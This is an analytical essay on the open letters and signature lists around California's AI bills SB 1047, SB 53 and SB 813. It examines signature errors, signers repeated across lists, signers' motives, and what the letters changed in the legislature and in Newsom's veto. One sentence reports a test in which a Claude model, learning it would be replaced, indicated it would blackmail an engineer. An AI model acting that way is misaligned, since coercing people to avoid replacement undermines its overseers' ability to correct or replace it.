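All of this assumes that the names are real and that each person appears once. The best-known failure is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which people could sign through a web form. In *FLI open letter*, an online discussion of the text, readers soon found false entries, including one for LeCun. One reader estimated that checking email addresses would delay prominent names by 6 to 48 hours but would preserve trust in the rest. The delay seems worthwhile, since a false name reported in a newspaper can discredit the real ones.

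The veto letter on SB 1047, *Open Letter*, also collected names through a web form. Mike Maples, Ron Williams, Bryan Vann and Dean Gebert each appear twice, so its 228 entries represent at most 224 people. Three of the four worked at the startup Kindo, whose nine entries come from six people. Two of the repeated entries differ slightly from the originals ("VP of Mktg, Kindo" and later "VP of Marketing, Kindo AI"), so software that looked for exact copies would have missed them. Five signers gave only one name, and one signer entered "Keep California competitive" as a job title.

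At least twelve of the messages to Newsom are placeholder text that reads "This is a message from" followed by the signer's name. Two people whose messages appear on the page, Arun Rao of UCLA and John Murzaku of Stony Brook University, are missing from the list itself. The page says it was last updated in September 2023, months before the bill was introduced.

These look like the errors of a hurried volunteer effort, not fraud. People forget that they have signed, and organizers have little time to clean up a spreadsheet in a campaign's last weeks. The duplicates inflate the total by less than 2 percent, too little to matter, but they show that no one was checking the list closely. Readers therefore have less reason to trust entries that are hard to verify, such as "Brian, CEO, Mind Machine Learning".

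Anonymous signatures need more checking than named ones because readers can't check them. For example, readers can't tell whether two entries reading "Anonymous, currently OpenAI" are two people. The February 2026 letter backing Anthropic against the Pentagon carried only verified names, and Engadget reported that its organizers also said they had no ties to any AI company, party or advocacy group. An anonymous list can offer little more assurance than that. The organizers' independence matters because only they know the names, and a group campaigning for a bill has a reason to accept doubtful signatures.

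Signature counts also change after a letter is published. The copy of "Pacing the Frontier" that akrolsmir saved on 28 July has 330 signers from OpenAI, and Trask counted 350 the same evening. A fair comparison between letters uses counts taken the same length of time after publication, but few news reports do this.

### The same people on several lists

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the right-to-warn letter and, with Lawrence Lessig, signed both of the professors' letters for SB 1047. Hinton also signed the lab employees' statement as a former Google employee. He and Bengio had earlier headed the signers of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Future of Life Institute staff had also consulted Bengio and Russell when writing the letter calling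 for a pause, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*.

In April 2025, all four professors signed a letter from scholars to California lawmakers supporting a different bill, SB 813. The letter, published by the organization Fathom (2025), has 21 signatories. Three others, Anthony Aguirre, Mark Nitzberg and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had also signed the academics' letter for SB 1047, so a third of the SB 813 signatories had signed an earlier letter.

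| Text | Names | Already on an earlier text in this table |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsers of the right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | 3 | – |
| Professors' letter for SB 1047, August 2024 | 4 | 3 |
| Academics' letter for SB 1047, September 2024 | 81 | 4 |
| Scholars' letter for SB 813, April 2025 | 21 | 7 |
| Total | 109 | 14 |

The four lists have 109 signatures from 95 people, so adding them up counts some experts more than once. The double counting is modest, but it would be worse for a reader who remembers only the famous names, because those are the ones that recur.

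If separate letters were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply. Three letters with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which would raise an even prior to 77 percent. But if the same organizers approach the same circle of people each time, the second letter was nearly certain to appear once the first had, whatever most researchers think. Its ratio is then close to 1, and the reader's estimate should stay near the 60 percent that the first letter supports. A journalist who writes that experts have "again" called for regulation may be reporting repeated efforts by one group.

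Three doctoral students who signed the academics' letter also signed "Pacing the Frontier" after joining AI companies. A legislator who treats academics and lab staff as two separate groups that happen to agree is counting these three people in both.

When the same people sign more than one letter, readers can still learn something about those people. SB 1047 and SB 813 were very different bills. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to new penalties. Supporters of SB 813 described a voluntary system in which independent bodies, accredited by the Attorney General, would set safety standards, and developers who opted in would receive certain legal protections. The seven scholars who signed in support of both bills evidently cared more about getting some kind of oversight than about one theory of liability. The SB 813 signers wrote that they might disagree about other policies, and the academics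 had introduced themselves the same way the year before.

### Why people sign

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether people who signed the 2023 pause letter agreed with it. The letter attracted over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signers from their own university. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including professors of computer science and law and company executives on five continents.

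Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, of the University of the Witwatersrand, probably described the typical decision when he said that a signer weighs up a document and asks whether its sentiment is right on average.

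The respondents agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, but they signed to reach different audiences. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, wanted regulators to act, because "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Others wanted to reach the public. Joe Kwon, a researcher on model behavior, would have been content with more attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

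The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It was a course paper without peer review, the sample is tiny, and it includes only people who had signed. Signers with reservations may also have been more likely to reply, since they had more to discuss. The study therefore doesn't show that most of the 50,000 signers disagreed with the letter. Even so, 21 interviews are enough to refute the assumption that a signature implies belief in the text, especially since the interviewees were experts the organizers had approached early, who might be expected to agree with it most closely.

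People are less likely to sign a letter about a bill just to start a conversation, since few would ask a governor to enact a law they thought harmful for that reason. A person who signed the academics' letter wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047, or at least did not mind if he did. The signer's reasons are still unknown. One might have feared engineered pandemics, and another might have cared mainly about the whistleblower rules.

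The comments on "Pacing the Frontier" are the closest recent equivalent to the students' interviews, and show the same range of views at companies where the models are far more capable. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped the governance would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. In a comment on akrolsmir's list, Laura Weidinger made her support conditional, writing that "if it's true" that AI will matter as much as electricity, its introduction should be intentional.

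People outside the companies also interpreted the signatures. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. David Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes. thezvi went further and called many lab employees "terrified" of how fast things would go. Some surely are, but only about 6 percent of the signers left a public comment, and they were self-selected, so the comments cannot show whether Sawyer's doubts or the fear thezvi describes is more common.

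A shorter text reduces the problem because there is less in it to disagree with. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is a single sentence, so people are unlikely to have signed it while rejecting most of it. Its organizers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and John Schulman gave the same reason for signing in 2026. Common knowledge means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this. A researcher who is privately worried may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, so a public list can change what colleagues are willing to say. Later signatures therefore depend partly on earlier ones, which is another reason not to count them as independent opinions.

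### What a sampled survey can add

A survey of a random sample of researchers or lab staff could show how common a view is. If a pollster asks 400 randomly chosen employees of a company whether they support a particular bill, and all of them answer, the result will usually be within about five percentage points of the level of support among all staff.

In practice, many people do not answer. Struckman and Kupiec heard from 26 percent of those they contacted. If 100 of the 400 reply and 60 of them support the bill, the 60 percent support among respondents may not hold for the whole sample. Support there could be as low as 15 percent, if all the nonrespondents oppose the bill, or as high as 90 percent, if they all support it.

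An anonymous survey is a better guide to expert opinion than a letter because people who disagree can say so. A letter lists only supporters, so readers can't tell opponents from people who are undecided or never heard of it. Supporters and opponents also take about the same risk in answering an anonymous survey, while signing a letter against an employer's policy is much riskier than staying silent. Pollsters know whom they asked, so they can check whether, for example, safety researchers replied more often than engineers, and adjust the results.

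Poor wording can spoil a survey as easily as it can spoil a letter. Respondents who "support AI regulation" might include both people who wanted SB 1047 and people who opposed it in favor of federal rules, as OpenAI said it did. A useful question would name the duties, such as outside audits or liability for catastrophic harm, and the models they apply to. Lab staff are also hard to sample, because the companies hold the staff lists and a company that opposes a bill has little reason to help. A pollster could use LinkedIn, as Trask did for his denominators, but the sample would have the same gaps as LinkedIn's data.

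Organizers of letters could easily supply part of this information. If they asked 200 people at OpenAI, and 15 signed, 45 replied that they disagreed and 140 did not respond, a legislator would learn more from those three numbers than from another 50 names. Few campaigns will volunteer such numbers, since doing so would also give opponents their best statistic.

### Claims that a few names can support

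Some disputes do not depend on how common a view is. One verified, well-informed signer is a counterexample to the claim that only outsiders with no knowledge of the technology fear advanced AI, and the lab employees' statement had more than a hundred. Fifteen OpenAI employees had no obvious reason to ask for a bill that their company opposed unless at least some of them believed in it. In the terms used above, their letter has a very large likelihood ratio, because the chance of seeing it if nobody at OpenAI supported SB 1047 is close to zero.

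People who signed publicly also accepted some risk of trouble at work. This is evidence that their belief was strong enough to outweigh the risk, at least for the 37 at companies that opposed the bill. It does not apply to people who signed with their employer's approval.

The veto letter is equally good evidence that some experts opposed the bill. Surya Ganguli, Ion Stoica and LeCun understand machine learning as well as most of the bill's supporters do, so the two lists together show that experts disagreed. Adding more names to either list would not have changed this.

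For technical claims, the value of a signature depends on what the signer knows. The employees said that companies could feasibly test their models for severe risks. The number of signatures did not affect whether this was true. If it was, a few people who had run such tests could have shown it by explaining what they did. A legislative committee could have learned more by questioning two of them for an hour than by counting signatures.

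## What the letters changed

Anthropic's letter had the clearest effect on SB 1047. Wiener said that his amendments of 15 August 2024 took the company's concerns into account, and several of them closely follow its requests. Scientists' letters had less visible effects. Committee staff quoted two of them to lawmakers, and business groups passed others on. An eight-word phrase from a congresswoman's letter reappears in Newsom's veto message.

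### Letters in the legislative record

In the summer of 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used two older sign-on letters to persuade lawmakers that regulation was urgent. They quoted at length from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause and reproduced the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. They also listed well-known signers, including Russell, Musk, Bengio, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, so lawmakers could compare the executives' warnings with their companies' objections.

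The same staff recalled a third list of names, those of the 1,200 experts who endorsed 23 principles for developing AI responsibly. The principles came from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, and the state legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution. Staff described them as aspirational.

In 2025 the committee's staff quoted the extinction statement again in their analysis of SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). By then they could also cite other evidence, including a test in which a Claude model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and indicated that it would blackmail him over an affair. They added that experts disagreed considerably about the risk from deceptive AI.

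Staff used the letters to show that serious people feared a catastrophe. Neither 2023 letter could help a lawmaker choose between audits, shutdown duties and penalties. Staff also treated signatures as agreement with the letters' warnings, although most of the early pause-letter signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not expect the disasters described in parts of that letter.

Opponents of the bill cited letters in the same way. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, told the Assembly speaker that openness was critical to safe AI, citing a 2023 joint statement that Mozilla published. The statement shows that its signatories held this view, but the two members needed evidence that the view was correct.

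Business groups also reused letters. CalChamber quoted Fei-Fei Li's article and Lofgren's first letter in a 9 August bulletin, and the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised Lofgren the same day while joining the opposition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her too, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047*. Newsom's office could therefore have seen Lofgren's arguments several times, from organizations that seemed to have reached them separately.

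### What each side asked for and what it got

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on 23 July and asked for fifteen changes. Under its proposal, developers would publish a safety plan but decide what went into it. Before any disaster, the state would mostly limit penalties to companies that failed to publish or follow a plan or that lied about it. After a disaster, a company whose inadequate plan had contributed to it would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

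To justify the last part, Anthropic argued that no court would blame a laptop maker for a terrorist attack planned on its machine, because the maker could not have prevented it. An AI developer can train a model to refuse, and therefore owes the public some care. This argument is close to what the academics who supported SB 1047 wrote in September, and it goes against the carmaker and hammer analogies of the bill's opponents.

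| Request | Who made it | Result on 15 August |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Granted, but another agency took over three of its tasks |
| Drop most penalties before harm | Anthropic | Largely granted, though the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Judge reasonable care partly by the quality of the safety plan | Anthropic | Granted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Anthropic | Granted |
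| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Anthropic | Refused |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report incidents | Anthropic | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only on breaches of the safety plan | Anthropic | Refused, with a small concession on contractors |
| Protect open-weight releases from liability for misuse | University opponents, Li, Lofgren | Partly granted |
| Wait until the science of testing matures | University opponents, Lofgren | Refused, but with a looser legal standard |

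In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged the amended bill to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which seems fair. But Anthropic may not have caused every change it had wanted. Calvin credited the end of the pricing rules to startups and larger companies in general, and other critics had attacked the Frontier Model Division. Still, Wiener named Anthropic's concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Anthropic had promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it wanted.

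The university opponents and Lofgren had mostly asked legislators to abandon or postpone the bill, which left Wiener little to bargain over. His changes also helped open-source developers less than they appeared to. The new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning exempted more people who adapt models. But the academics had worried about the original developers' fear of liability, and those developers remained responsible for at least as many modified copies as before.

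The committee's staff had already noticed this problem. They compared a leaked estimate that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens (small units of text) with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth as many. Yet an outsider could have used nearly a third of a covered model's computing before taking over responsibility, and staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety for every amount of fine-tuning up to that limit. The committee responded by letting regulators adjust the computing thresholds from 2027.

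Wiener clarified that original developers were liable only if their model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. He also moved CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, to the University of California. Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford institute that Li co-directed, called the amendments "more about optics than substance" and said they appeased a couple of leading companies without addressing academics' real concerns. He was right that companies had fared better, though the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care helped anyone who might publish a large model.

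### Lofgren's letters and the replies

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener in a letter of 7 August that she rarely commented on state bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the bill relied on guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. She thought that it neglected "demonstrable" harms such as discrimination and deepfakes in favor of hypothetical ones, and that developers would stop releasing open models. She also made much the same argument as Li about the kill switch.

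Her most useful evidence was Meta's recent decision not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there. It suggests that a company facing strict rules may withhold a product without relocating, which is a better argument than the usual prediction that firms would leave the state. She did not show that Meta would have done the same in its home market, where it would have lost much more by withholding a model.

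Wiener wrote back on 11 August, repeating that the shutdown duty did not apply to published models. He pointed out that the legislature was considering about 30 other AI bills, several of them on the deepfakes and discrimination she had mentioned, and that NIST had just issued detailed draft guidance. He rejected her suggestion that the bill had moved quickly, noting that he had published an outline almost a year earlier. His case on the science was weaker because draft guidance is not an established method, and his argument that waiting for complete clarity would mean never legislating does not show that the methods of 2024 were good enough.

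Four days later Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and six other House Democrats urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to take a position, Government Technology reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to all nine in *Setting the Record Straight*, writing that it was surprising that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to obstruct a state.

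By 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo had adjusted their argument, crediting Wiener with "great improvements", especially the new public reports, and no longer mentioning a kill switch. The amendments or Wiener's correction could explain the omission. They still supported the whistleblower protections, citing press reports that OpenAI had illegally barred staff from raising safety risks. The employees' complaints about OpenAI had therefore reached two of the bill's leading critics and strengthened their support for these protections.

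The two members now relied more on federal authority. To prevent biological or chemical weapons, they wanted national controls on the physical materials, because someone in another state could publish a dangerous modified model that Californians could then download. But SB 1047 would have bound the original developer even if it was based elsewhere, and controls on materials would not prevent cyberattacks. The members argued more convincingly that the few companies the bill covered might come to influence their regulators.

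### The votes

Opposition in the state Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, while the letters were appearing. Six more senators voted in August than in May, so many of the new opponents may not have voted the first time. The vote count doesn't show why they voted no, and between the two votes senators had also heard from investors, companies and members of Congress.

The letters from the 81 academics and from lab employees came too late to affect any vote.

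### The veto message

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom (2024) took positions on most of the questions the signers had argued about, but he did not name any letter or signer.

| Newsom's point | Who had argued it | Who had argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models may be as dangerous as large ones | Business groups, by their own later account | Anthropic, which welcomed the bill's focus on large developers |
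| Rules should depend on how people use a system | NetChoice's coalition, Surya Ganguli | The 81 academics |
| Rules need empirical evidence | University opponents, the veto letter, Lofgren | The four professors, who thought the risks already justified testing |
| Rules must keep pace with the technology | Anthropic | No one, but Anthropic thought the amended bill was flexible |
| The state should act before a catastrophe | The four professors, lab employees | Those who called the risks hypothetical |
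| California may act if Congress does not | The four professors, Anthropic | Lofgren and Eshoo, OpenAI |

Newsom came closest to a particular letter in his demand for evidence. Lofgren had written that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. Such a long match is unlikely to be a coincidence. His staff may have taken the phrase from her letter or from a document that repeated it, such as CalChamber's bulletin. Lofgren claimed no credit for the wording, but in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) she recalled asking in her letters for a framework based on "empirical data".

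Newsom's wording also resembles Anthropic's August letter, though more loosely. Amodei had told him that strategies for reducing risk were "in a state of rapid evolution", and Newsom wrote that they were "rapidly evolving". But Amodei had drawn the opposite conclusion about the bill, because companies would write their own safety plans and could revise them.

Newsom left the researchers' main objection out of his veto message, which never mentioned open-source or open-weight models, university research, the kill switch or liability for other people's misuse. These arguments may have persuaded him anyway, but the message contains no evidence that Li or the university signers influenced him. He also rejected Lofgren's view that California should defer to Washington, writing that a state-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

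On the day of the veto, Wiener complained with some justification that Newsom's criticisms amounted to saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Newsom objected both that the bill ignored small models, a reason to regulate more developers, and that it could curtail innovation, a reason to regulate fewer. These objections are compatible only if the state can identify dangerous models by some measure other than size, and Newsom did not propose one. Wiener added, in the statement that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund released, that he would have welcomed this input while he could still amend the bill. In August, a spokesman for Newsom had said only that the governor would judge the bill on its merits.

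### Lobbying, party and company opposition

Newsom heard from many people who had not signed a researchers' letter. Investors were among the earliest. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment", and four days later the NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, told Wicks that more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised money since 2020. A coalition that included the Bay Area Council and NetChoice asked for a veto as the Assembly prepared to vote. The Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) cited Pelosi, local business groups and "national AI leaders" as fellow opponents. The AI Alliance later supported a veto too.

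Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" for the veto. She had an interest in that explanation, but it is at least compatible with the veto message, in which Newsom began his case by praising California's AI companies. He vetoed the bill even though, according to its supporters, more than 4,000 people called his office in September, over 7,000 signed a petition, and 77 percent of voters favored the bill.

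Party politics made the veto easier. Pelosi, the eight House members and Wiener all belonged to Newsom's own party, so he could reject the bill without siding with Republicans. The letters were part of the politics, since Lofgren's were a form of party pressure and Anthropic's were a form of company lobbying. A single veto cannot show whether the scientists' and employees' letters added anything to what politicians and companies were already telling Newsom.

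### The governor's advisers and SB 53

Newsom then appointed a working group led by one of the letter writers, Li, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li's public opposition to SB 1047 may have helped her get the post, though she would have been an obvious candidate without it.

SB 53 draws more on the group's June 2025 report than on any letter. The Assembly committee's analysis matches parts of the bill to the group's recommendations on publishing safety practices, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Like the right-to-warn signers a year earlier, the group had noticed that whistleblower protections left a gap for dangers that break no law. But legislators dropped independent audits, which the group favored, and set a revenue threshold of $500 million, although the group had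 warned against judging developers by their size.

Both sides now quoted the report. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, praised the bill for applying the group's principle of "trust but verify". The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups quoted the report's warning about size thresholds and its remark that small companies such as China's DeepSeek could build risky models. The three trade groups opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, a softer position than their demand for a veto the year before. The University of California, whose researchers had signed letters on both sides in 2024, registered its support.

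SB 53 can also help test Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, which he faulted for covering only the largest models and ignoring how people use them. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, puts its heaviest duties on the richest developers, and takes no more account of how people use a model, yet Newsom signed it. These faults cannot have been enough on their own to make him reject a bill, though perhaps he thought they mattered less in a law that mainly requires companies to disclose information.

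SB 53 included several changes that Anthropic had requested unsuccessfully in July 2024. Companies get 15 days to report most incidents, contractors have no whistleblower protection, and cloud providers do not have to check their customers. Legislators removed the protection for contractors to meet opponents' concerns, so Anthropic's letter may not have influenced that change. They also left out shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic supported SB 53 even though it had warned Newsom in August 2024 that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval.

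### SB 813 and the call to pace AI

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig also signed the April 2025 letter for SB 813, the bill for voluntary oversight. The signers argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies, and that independent experts could revise safety standards as it develops. Amodei had suggested a similar approach to Newsom the previous August, when he listed "a system of private regulators" among the ways to reward good safety plans.

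The signers of the letter that Fathom published called SB 813 the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". Eight months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had described SB 1047, which included compulsory tests and penalties, as the bare minimum for effective regulation. A voluntary scheme like SB 813's could meet that minimum only if its legal protections were attractive enough for every major developer to join. But protections that attractive might also shield companies that deserved to pay damages. The signers did not discuss this risk.

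SB 813 became law in September 2026, about seventeen months after the letter. Legislators can rewrite a bill many times in that period, so the four professors' support for the April 2025 text does not necessarily extend to the law. Still, the outcome suggests that the veto of SB 1047 had not made these signers unwelcome in Sacramento.

That month Wiener and the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York and Illinois also took up the language of the lab employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to "pace the frontier" through a framework that they would negotiate together and outsiders could verify. It did not mention the employees' letter, published five weeks earlier. It went further than the employees had by asking the companies to set up a pacing agreement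 immediately, because governments were likely to be too slow.

### Endorsements and public trust

Letters signed by scientists may also affect how the public sees the policy or scientists themselves. Researchers have tested this with endorsements on other subjects. In an experiment with 4,260 Americans, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, Floyd Zhang had some participants read that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president and others read about the journal's new design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and requested fewer of its articles on vaccines. The endorsement barely changed participants' views of the candidates.

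John Kotcher and colleagues got a milder result in 2017, when they showed 1,235 Americans one of six posts by a fictional climate scientist. Some posts only described research, while others urged action or backed a particular policy. The scientist lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. He kept it when he backed limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, so people seem to have reacted more to the policy he chose than to his taking a side.

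Newsom's decision resembled Kotcher's experiment more than Zhang's because the signers were backing a policy and Democrats were divided over it, which makes a partisan backlash against the signers less likely. People following SB 1047 saw two groups of eminent scientists disagree, but neither experiment showed readers such a disagreement.
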